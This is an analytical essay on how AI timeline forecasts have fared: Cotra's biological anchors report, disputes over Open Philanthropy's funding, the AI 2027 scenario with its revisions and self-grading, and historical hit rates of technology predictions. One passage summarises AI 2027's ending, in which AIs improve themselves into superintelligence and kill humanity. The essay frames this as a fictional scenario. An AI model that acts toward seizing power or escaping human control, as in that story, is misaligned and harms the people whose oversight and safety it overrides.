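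Some forum critics disagree with Alexander and point to models that use extra computation on a problem before answering, a method that became popular in 2024. They consider this exactly the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted. Alexander thinks it was too small, on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, to explain Cotra's error. How much credit Yudkowsky deserves depends partly on how big a change has to be to count as a new method, and he didn't define that in advance.

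In the dialogue, his imaginary opponents reasonably asked how he could know that the biological estimate was too late if it gave no information about the date. He conceded "some justice" in this, but replied that the method was uninformative and that his own view of AI, which didn't depend on it, led him to expect an earlier date. Later events support that expectation more than his claim that the method was uninformative.

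### The charge against Open Philanthropy

In December 2025 Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy, which had paid for the report, and effective altruists in Oxford and elsewhere of letting bad timelines and bad estimates of the danger control their funding. He recalled foundation employees telling him that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the views behind its grants. He asked for evidence that before ChatGPT, either someone who expected AI sooner or put the risk of ruin above 10% had real power over large sums, or the foundation had used its reputation to promote such views. He said that merely tolerating dissent in discussions would not count.

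Carlsmith estimated in his report that the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI was about 5%. He listed the steps that would lead to disaster and multiplied their probabilities. Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". If someone gives each of six steps a 60% chance, the product is about 5%. If each chance should have been 80%, the right answer is 26%, so moderately underestimating every step makes the total far too low. Such an estimate can go wrong this way, but the example doesn't show that Carlsmith's did. He later raised his estimate, but that is weaker evidence than an outcome would be, and no outcome yet shows whether 5% was reasonable.

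People with inside knowledge of the foundation rejected Yudkowsky's account. One wrote that many staff had median forecasts of under thirty years for AI's arrival and put the risk above 10%, and that most of the AI safety money, as far as they could tell, went to projects aimed at such scenarios. Staff thought they could make more difference if AI came soon. Yudkowsky had compared the foundation to an expert in an expensive suit who tells the passengers of a sinking ship that there is a 10% chance it will sink within a week. Another participant replied that the expert was also one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink early.

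There was better evidence against the charge about Oxford. A researcher who ran an exercise at the university's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 had kept the timelines that eight people drew. Their medians for AGI ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle one was 2034. Another participant recalled that in the same year the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had a median of fifteen years, or about 2032.

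The written timelines deserve more weight than the recollections, which hindsight may have distorted. Staff who now expect AI soon may remember their 2019 timelines as shorter than they were. Yudkowsky's memory of what employees told him may be distorted in the same way. Sorting the foundation's public grants by the scenario each was meant for would be a better test than anyone's memory, but the insider offered only a general impression.

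Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He said that a funder who thinks disaster is distant and unlikely, but pays for some research "just in case", tends to get papers that do more harm than good. He also said that when Open Philanthropy ran a contest inviting people to change its views on AI, it gave all the prize money to entrants who argued for longer timelines and lower risk. If so, this is evidence about which arguments the judges found persuasive. But many outsiders, including superforecasters, expected even slower progress than Cotra did, so the entries may have leaned that way too.

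### Did the acceptable answer come first?

Commenting on Alexander's review, the AI researcher Richard Ngo offered another explanation, that social pressure may have largely settled the date in advance. If Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Ngo was not accusing her of dishonesty, since he thinks most people reason this way most of the time. He noticed that Cotra and Carlsmith had both later revised their estimates in the direction that opinion around them was moving. Cotra had attributed many of her changes to further thought and conversation rather than to events. Ngo also noted that both revisions came before ChatGPT's release, when the mood changed most, which weakens his case.

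Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him less inclined to believe this. Only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed, so Cotra had little freedom to choose another rate, and most of her other inputs proved roughly right. He said her date would still have been much too late even if she had adjusted the study's rate upwards.

Ngo answered by pointing to Cotra's 2022 update, in which Cotra gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036 and moved her median to about 2040. Her main reasons were that a less capable AI might be transformative, that training with short horizons might be enough, and that progress had been surprisingly fast. Ngo counted about five changes, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. So in 2020 Cotra did have other ways to reach an earlier date, and Alexander's reply doesn't rule out social pressure. But nearly any model with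 a dozen uncertain inputs has room for adjustment, and having that room doesn't show that anyone used it to please colleagues. Ngo's suspicion would look much stronger if earlier drafts of Cotra's spreadsheet showed that she had repeatedly changed inputs after seeing an early date but left them alone after a late one.

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, found a flaw in Cotra's method. To estimate how inefficiently AI uses computation compared with the brain, Cotra compared other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020. Someone who made them in 2000 would have got about the same answer, even though algorithms improve about 190-fold in twenty years at the rate Cotra assumed. A forecaster who repeats the exercise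 every few years will therefore keep underestimating current algorithms, and the predicted date will keep moving later. Anyone could have noticed this in 2020. Alexander, who had studied the report closely, wondered whether everyone had missed it.

### The number, the method and its use

Cotra's date could still prove right. She defined transformative AI as software that would speed up economic growth tenfold if people used it wherever it was profitable. The world economy grows by 2% to 3% a year, so a tenfold speedup would mean growth of 20% to 30% a year, enough to double the economy in about four years. This has not happened, and one participant in the December dispute still expects it around 2045. Alexander says that her conclusion was twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with current forecasts of AGI, which may also be wrong. AGI could also arrive in 2032 and take another fifteen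 years to transform the economy. However, researchers have since measured the rate of algorithmic progress and found that her estimate was too low for large models.

Some of the method's faults were visible from the start. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach of combining very different anchors (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*). The anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and one of them counts the computation of every animal in history by treating them all as nematode worms. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out and that the most plausible one alone gives nearly the same date. A forum critic compared this to an economist whose growth forecast allows for the Second Coming at one extreme and generous aliens at the other. The extremes might cancel out, but nobody would trust the economist's judgement about the cases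 in between.

The method also had an advantage, which was that people could change any input they disagreed with. Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version and got 2030. Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet around the time it came out, correcting each parameter as he saw fit, and getting a median of about 2030. If he remembers correctly, her own model could already produce the date that many people now find plausible. Yudkowsky objected that a method which gives 2030 as readily as 2050 is just an elaborate way of stating an intuition. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuition. Both points seem partly right. People couldn't use the model to decide which inputs to believe, but they could use it to see what they disagreed about, and critics could find the weakest number because Cotra had pointed it out herself.

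Whether Open Philanthropy misused the report is a separate question. Cotra (2020) announced it in *Draft report on AI timelines* and asked people not to spread its main charts without context, since the conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view". That counts against treating her median as official policy. But Karnofsky wrote that the method was the biggest influence on his timelines apart from his trust in other people's judgement, so the foundation can't dismiss it as one employee's exercise. Yudkowsky blames the foundation more than he blames Cotra.

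The report gave transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, so even a funder who accepted all its numbers had good reason to prepare for an early arrival. If Open Philanthropy neglected that possibility, it misread the forecast. The insider believes most of Open Philanthropy's money did go to such scenarios, in which case the 2050 median did less damage than Yudkowsky claims.

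## AI 2027 and the dispute over its date

Daniel Kokotajlo, who got a median of about 2030 from Cotra's spreadsheet, became far better known for the forecast *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It tells the story of an invented company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up AI research. The story begins in 2025. In early 2027 OpenBrain's AIs take over all its programming, and by the end of that year they have improved themselves into superintelligence. The story has a hopeful ending, in which people slow down, and another in which they race on and the AIs kill everyone a few years later to make room for solar parks and data centres.

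The authors said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They found most claims about the future frustratingly vague, so they made theirs as concrete as they could, even though this meant showing only one of many possible futures. Some details were unlikely, such as the particular goals the AIs adopt in the story, which Lifland told AXRP had maybe a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

Many readers took AI 2027 seriously because of Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", about the next five years of AI. His co-author Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo "got it all right", and then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports in mid-2024 and AI's first victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He had also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. Alexander was not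 a neutral judge, since he was introducing a scenario he had helped write. But two of these three errors put events too late, which doesn't fit the view that Kokotajlo always expects them too soon.

AI 2027 had several authors, who did not agree on a date. Two of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland, later published their past median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, which they defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

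| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The team began its first draft in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. The subtitle of Alexander's launch post, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", reflected the change.

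### Postponing the end of the world

In November 2025 Kokotajlo posted that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He wrote that his team's timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published and were now "a bit longer still", around 2030 with lots of uncertainty. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated this as a confession. He wrote that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was", and that even Kokotajlo now agreed it probably wouldn't arrive this decade. By Marcus's account, Krishnan was "frankly pissed that he was sold a bill of goods". The following month Krishnan remarked that "timelines keep expanding".

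Krishnan was right about 2025. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2030 within the year, and Lifland's had moved four years since April. But Krishnan was wrong about the longer record, because Kokotajlo's median fell by more than forty years between 2018 and the end of 2022.

Marcus deserves credit for objecting early. When the scenario came out, he called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and said its logic was thin. He also gave only a very small probability to the future going exactly as described, but that is true of every detailed scenario, including one in which AI stalls, and the authors had said much the same about theirs. He also exaggerated how far Kokotajlo had moved toward his view. Someone with a median of about 2030 thinks the odds of AGI this decade are close to even, while Marcus wrote as if it had never had a chance.

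Marcus then claimed that the United States had built its entire national AI policy around the idea that AGI was imminent. Vice President JD Vance did seem to refer to AI 2027 in a May 2025 interview. But Sacks and Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, had publicly dismissed that idea in August, after the release of GPT-5.

The jokes returned in January 2026, after the team published a new forecasting model. Qubit ran a Hungarian article titled *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), or "AI isn't developing fast enough, the end of the world has to be postponed". The article adds that there is bad news for people waiting for the end, since the new estimates don't include a date for it. In Japan, the technology editor 一色 (Isshiki, 2026) reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the forecast had slipped by about four years. The new model's default dates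 were May 2031 for AI that writes software almost by itself and July 2034 for superintelligence. Isshiki had thought the original scenario was close to fortune-telling, but recalled also thinking that people were making too much fuss about ChatGPT.

The team complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared the old modal date with the new model's output, and had presented dates based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. The newspapers were wrong to do this, but the revision is not small even when medians are compared with medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since April 2025, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

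Some of the coverage was more careful than its headlines. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's report, mentions that 2027 was only the "most likely" date and that some team members expected later ones. The business magazine Inc. was less accurate, claiming in its headline that Kokotajlo had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027, which doesn't happen even in the scenario. The team says it wrote to the publications and that only one answered, denying any error.

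### How 2027 can be the likeliest year and 2030 the median

Here are invented chances for a forecaster who might have written such a scenario.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in this year | 8% | 14% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 48% |
| AGI has arrived by the end of it | 8% | 22% | 34% | 44% | 52% | |

The forecaster's mode for the arrival of AGI is 2027 and her median is 2030. She gives a 78% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027. She can honestly name 2027 as the most likely year, answer "around 2030" when asked for a date, and expect 2028 to begin without AGI.

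A small change in a forecast can also change its mode. If she moved two percentage points of probability from 2027 to 2028, her mode would become 2028 and a scenario named after it would need a new title, even though her median would still be 2030 and she would have barely changed her mind.

This explains how the title could differ from Kokotajlo's median in April 2025. It doesn't explain the later revisions, and he didn't claim that it did. In his November post, he said that his timelines had grown longer since publication.

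The way the team wrote the story may also have made its dates earlier. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. Choosing the most likely next step each time can produce an unlikely total. Suppose AI has to pass through four stages, and each independently has a 50% chance of taking six months, a 30% chance of taking a year and a 20% chance of taking two years. A story that uses the most likely length for each stage ends after two years. But there is only about a 6% chance that all four stages go that quickly, and the median total is three and a half years. The team says 2027 was also the most likely year in their overall forecasts, so the method may not have distorted the headline date much. It could still have made individual steps look too quick.

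### What the title conveyed

A more serious charge is that the title and the vivid story conveyed more certainty than the team had. There is good evidence for this. The team did not add a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 was the mode, and that the medians were later, until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after the scenario went online. A detailed story also tends to seem more probable than a bare claim, although each added detail makes it less probable. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Careful readers could find the uncertainty, but many people saw the title and never looked for it.

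Even people who shared the fears behind AI 2027 disliked its title. Yudkowsky thought it damaged the authors' credibility, and it wasn't Kokotajlo's own first choice. The story takes place in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median forecast when drafting began, but this doesn't explain why the year stayed in the title after he moved his median to 2028.

The year in the title gave readers a specific date to check, and a vaguer title might have let the authors claim success whatever happened. But they could have kept the year and printed each author's median directly under the title. The charge is a fair criticism of how they presented the forecast, but it doesn't affect whether 2028 or 2031 was a reasonable median.

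### A critic who checked the model

A blogger who posts as titotal examined the model behind AI 2027's dates months before anyone joked about postponement. The team had published two versions of the model alongside the scenario. One extended the trend in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human. The other estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and how long it would then take to close the remaining gaps to a superhuman programmer.

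One of titotal's main targets was the assumption that the time horizon might grow "superexponentially", with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four and a half months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 months.

The assumed acceleration would take less than four years to make AI able to complete tasks of any length, however short the tasks it can complete today. Such a forecast depends far more on this assumption than on measurements of current AI.

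The team apologised for posting a graph on Twitter that did not show a typical path of its own model. It dropped an argument for superexponential growth that relied on the gap between companies' internal and public models. It also agreed that it perhaps should not have used RE-Bench in the model at all. The team admitted to guessing the highest score AI could reach on RE-Bench, but defended this because it thought a guess was better than fitting no curve.

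In July 2025 Lifland changed his median forecast from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and "downlift", apparently a reference to a METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. In December the team replaced the model.

Ridicule may also have had some effect, since the team added its note to the foreword the same month Marcus published his post. But the note only clarified the forecast. The technical criticism gave the authors specific errors to fix, and it came before anyone could know how the forecast would turn out.

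### How the authors graded themselves

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It expresses the result as a "pace", where 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. As a rough example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had leading companies worth $500 billion by June, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October. The increase took about six months instead of two, so on a simple count of months the pace was about a third.

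AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Growth in computing power mostly matched the forecast, although the team thought that no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

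METR's coding time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the team originally shared, which contained an error. The team reported both numbers. Judging the model by the corrected path is reasonable, but people who saw only the graph can fairly hold the team to what it showed them.

The team grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave a pace of between 58% and 66%, and settled on "roughly 65%". Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median 84%, both more favorable to the forecast. The team rejected those figures because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considered less informative about what AI can do.

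At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 become 32 months, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become 51. The take-off that fills 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, so it moved the take-off to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

An earlier independent check seemed more favorable. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that progress was about one month behind the scenario, with essentially every prediction for August fulfilled by the end of September. However, August ended only about five months after publication, so events had taken six months to cover five months of the scenario. At that pace, about 83%, the scenario would end six or seven months late. The check also acknowledged that these predictions were the easiest to verify.

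The team considered most of its descriptive predictions on track, including the arrival of AI agents that were impressive but unreliable. One clear exception was the leading company's lead over its rivals, which the scenario put at three to nine months and the team estimated at zero to two months in reality. On this point, Sacks had described 2025 more accurately than AI 2027 did.

### Objections to the grades

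Forecasters who grade themselves decide what counts as a correct prediction. The AI 2027 team admitted that one passage, about how companies train models to follow instructions, was already true when it published the scenario. A reader complained that the scenario predicted companies would update their models "frequently" without defining the word, and gave the prediction a B or B minus. The same reader asked how the team could grade a prediction about the leading company's advantage without saying which company was in the lead.

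The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are not directly related to what AI can do in the real world. AI's "uplift" to software research, the factor by which it speeds that research up, had grown at only 17% of the predicted pace. This was a serious weakness, because the whole scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. One of the authors replied that revenue was directly related to real-world capabilities and was ahead of the scenario's forecast. They said the low uplift score was largely due to having overestimated uplift in early 2025, so that by the end of the year it had only reached about the level where they thought it had begun. That explains the 17%, but it also means they had misjudged how useful AI already was when they wrote the scenario.

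In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave higher grades in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, ranging from roughly 70% to 90% depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. They calculated that at 75%, AI would automate coding in mid-2027.

Some of the rise may come from a change in which predictions the team counted. For the August figure, the team removed older predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which it had done badly, and its late-2025 predictions about computing power. Removing the benchmark predictions probably raised the average, while removing the computing power predictions probably lowered it, since computing power had mostly been on pace. Without a calculation on the same set of predictions, it is hard to tell how much progress had sped up.

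The August update also reported failed predictions. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, but it had apparently not done so. The worst miss was on how prominent AI was in the public mind, and the team wondered whether it should have chosen a different survey. It may be right, but forecasters are much more likely to question a measure after a wrong prediction than after a correct one.

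The measured pace also can't show whether the scenario's later events are plausible. Most of the predictions graded so far concern fairly ordinary progress in 2025 and 2026, which many people who reject the scenario could also have expected. The disputed claim is that progress speeds up sharply once AI can do AI research. AI could progress at 75% or even 100% of the scenario's early pace and then never speed up that way.

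### Back to 2027

In 2026 the forecast dates began to move earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. Lifland's date moved earlier by a similar amount. In August the team shortened its timelines again, slightly.

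The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

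Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. The AI Futures team calculated that AI itself had caused a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which would put the real world five months ahead of the scenario.

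The team's own model also failed to predict this. Less than three months earlier, even the version with Kokotajlo's assumptions had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The team offered possible explanations but couldn't reach a strong conclusion about what had gone wrong. It then made new forecasts using several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods extrapolate from the same recent surge at Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be.

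Outsiders can't fully check the surge either. Anthropic said it redacted the report to avoid helping other AI developers move faster, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the team's update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

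Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the forecasts were too fast all along. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, he finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than AI 2027 projected. Between June and October 2026, he writes, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than in the scenario. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company hadn't released enough detail. So he and the AI Futures team mostly relied on evidence about different companies, and both could be right if Anthropic has accelerated and its rivals haven't. Comparable figures from Anthropic on real tasks would do a lot to settle the disagreement.

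The November forecast is also bolder than the one critics mocked a year earlier. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland both had median AGI dates later than 2027. In November 2026 the whole team called a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 likely. If 2027 ends without one, and nobody has substantially slowed AI development, they won't be able to say that 2027 was only the most likely single year.

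## How forecasts of technology and of AI have fared

AI 2027 is one team's forecast, so even a clear success or failure would show little about how well people foresee technology in general. A few researchers have tried to measure this by counting how many predictions on old lists came true. They report hit rates from 3% to 76%, and much of the spread comes from whose predictions they chose and what they counted as correct.

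### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. For a study published in 2002, Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each one on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?"). About 45% of the predictions had an average rating of 2 or lower, which he counted as accurate.

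The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, cheap missile defence and mining with nuclear explosives. The test was strict. A prediction failed if seven experts rated it 2 and the eighth thought it hadn't quite happened yet, because that made the average 2.125.

In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) finds it hard to tell whether 45% is good. Nobody in 1967 asked other well-informed people how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were, so we don't know which predictions were bold and which were obvious. Many predictions were also vague, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", and the experts agreed least about those.

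He is more confident that Kahn and Wiener were too sure of themselves. They wrote that some responsible opinion gave each innovation "a great likelihood", and that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these estimates. This could mean that they expected nearly all of the innovations, or only that they gave most of them good odds. Muehlhauser found a clue in a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have taken an even-money bet, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is 5 to 1 in favour, or 83%, so they should have given everything on the main list a higher probability. If they gave each innovation 92%, their average Brier score was about 0.47, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50%.

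### Military technology

Forecasters of military technology seem to have done much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, extracted 81 statements about warfare in 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, which ranged from a think-tank report to an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. One statement was that an unmanned ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average grade was 0.76.

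One rule made success easier by counting a fully tested prototype in any developed country, even if the technology wasn't in regular use. The sources also contradicted each other. One said that no ground or air platform would carry an electromagnetic gun, while another put such a gun on an aircraft, so the list was almost certain to include a correct forecast. But if a source had said that a technology was possible provided that research went well, Kott and Perconti dropped the condition and graded the claim without it, which made success harder.

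A bigger gap, which they acknowledge, is that they counted predicted technologies that failed to appear, but not technologies that appeared without any of the five sources predicting them. An army that prepared for all 81 predicted technologies could still lose to an enemy using one that the sources missed.

The 38 statements about sensors, computing and command scored 0.87 on average, and the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. Albright had similarly found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. He suggests that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters only had to extend the trend. This is mildly encouraging for AI forecasts, which often rely on the price of computation.

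Kott and Perconti also cite a study by Fye and colleagues with far lower success rates, about 38% for technology forecasts covering the next ten years and only 14% for longer-range ones. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted date, within 30% of the forecast's time horizon. If someone predicted in 2000 that a technology would arrive in 2020, it had to arrive between 2014 and 2026. A technology that arrived in 2010 would have failed this test but passed Kott and Perconti's, because it existed by the predicted date. Their 76% and Fye's 14% therefore measure different things. Knowing that something will exist by 2020 may be enough to decide what research to fund, but a dispute about whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2035 is about the date.

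### Three science-fiction writers

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes Holden Karnofsky's attempt to learn how well thoughtful people predict the distant future when they haven't been picked for being right. He asked the research group Arb to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb used only nonfiction, since the three are famous for their stories, and found predictions in 475 files covering about a third of their nonfiction.

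These are the results for predictions made at least thirty years ahead. Karnofsky left out the ambiguous cases and near misses when he calculated the hit rates. The last column gives the hit rates if all of them count as misses.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if those are misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
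| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Most of the predictions Arb scored had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Some of the verdicts therefore depend on a deadline the writer never set.

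Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty. On the harder ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17, again excluding ambiguous cases. But the raters already knew what had happened, so hindsight bias may have led them to mark some impressive successes as easy. For example, Clarke predicted in 1964 that within perhaps fifty years someone could do business from Bali as well as from London. Arb's final scores don't count this prediction as difficult, though Karnofsky finds it more impressive than any of Clarke's successes that are counted as difficult.

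Leech (2022), writing for Arb in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky argued that if casual predictions do this well, people should take careful ones seriously. He noted that the three writers had apparently guessed without much effort, while Open Philanthropy's staff had spent thousands of hours on their reports about AI.

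### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Dan Luu, whose grading of an AI sceptic came up earlier, also reviewed predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached a much harsher conclusion. Most of the predictions were too vague or too distant to grade. The three people he could score as a percentage got 3%, 7% and 10%.

Karnofsky's review covered writers famous for their novels, while Luu's covered futurists famous for their predictions. Someone who wants a career as a futurist has a reason to predict startling changes, which usually don't happen. Neither group closely resembles the researchers who forecast AI today.

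This can't be the whole explanation, because the two men also disagree about the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Karnofsky calls his record something between "mediocre" and "fine", while Luu gives him 7%. Karnofsky relied partly on volunteers' grades for 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, on a scale of "true", "weakly true", "weakly false" and "false". About 12% of all their grades were "true". Luu objects that this total means little because the volunteers skipped whichever predictions they liked. He averaged the grades for each prediction instead, and only 3 of the 105 (about 3%) came out as "true". Using the same grades, a forum reader who took the most common one for each prediction got 14 (about 13%).

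Luu also thinks near misses should count as misses. That matters for Kurzweil, since Karnofsky grouped "weakly true" with "true", but it makes little difference to the science-fiction writers' scores. Even if every ambiguous case counts as a miss, which is stricter than Luu asks for, Asimov's score drops only from 44% to 35%.

Luu's complaint about vagueness is more damaging. Arb gave the grade "unambiguously right" to a passage that only asked questions about computers in professional sport, and to a claim that society "may well" make full use of computers to foster creativity. Luu wouldn't have graded either, because nothing could have proved them wrong. He also objects to giving credit for predictions that an existing trend, such as worsening pollution, would continue. He gives examples but doesn't recount the results, so it isn't clear how far the writers' hit rates would fall.

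Strict grading can understate how much a forecaster got right. In 2004 the software engineer Steve Yegge, a forecaster Luu admires, made nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years. Luu gives him 4.5 out of 9 if he reads them literally and 7 or 8 if he gives credit for getting the direction right. A reader who wants to know what the world will be like may care more about the second score, but a lenient grader can find some truth in almost any prediction.

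Even the number of predictions depends on the grader. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had language models extract and grade the predictions in one Asimov article. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions, depending on the run. A more consistent model found 15 in a typical run. Ten of these matched predictions in Arb's list, and the model gave seven of them the same grade as Arb. Spicer had already adjusted his instructions to bring the grades closer to Arb's, so independent graders might agree less often.

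Both reviews also lack a baseline for how likely the predictions seemed when they were made. Asimov's 44% would be impressive if well-informed people in 1964 would have given his predictions a 20% chance on average, but poor if they would have given them 60%. Luu notes that Kurzweil's successes tended to be dull ones, such as the absence of a giant economic collapse. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets, which Luu attributes to his betting against people who make rash claims. Caplan's record shows good judgement about which claims are rash, but his method would not have predicted the internet.

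Luu argues that the futurists failed because most of them applied one big idea to everything and knew little about the subjects they discussed. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and expected it to rise by more than a year annually within a decade. According to Luu, the real annual increase was 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. The people who did well in Luu's review, such as Microsoft's leaders in the early 1990s, knew their field in detail. But he picked them from memory, and admits this may have biased the comparison.

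This is why Karnofsky's argument from effort doesn't persuade Luu. He thinks probabilities and calibration training help only if forecasters understand the data behind their main numbers, and he doubts that the biological anchors researchers knew enough about computer chips. The objection is reasonable, though the report's inputs on hardware prices turned out to be among its better ones.

Karnofsky's evidence shows that people can sometimes say something useful about technology thirty years ahead, but it can't show how likely any particular prediction is to come true. Asimov's 44% success rate is an average over predictions about things like phones, hovering vehicles and Mars landings, so it doesn't mean that transformative AI has a 44% chance of arriving.

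### What AI researchers expected

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's. The review was done long before modern language models, so it shows how people used to guess but is weak evidence about forecasters who now have detailed measurements.

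Katja Grace's surveys asked AI researchers in 2016 and again in 2022 when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had met earlier than the 2022 panel expected and none that it had met on time or late. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being met that early.

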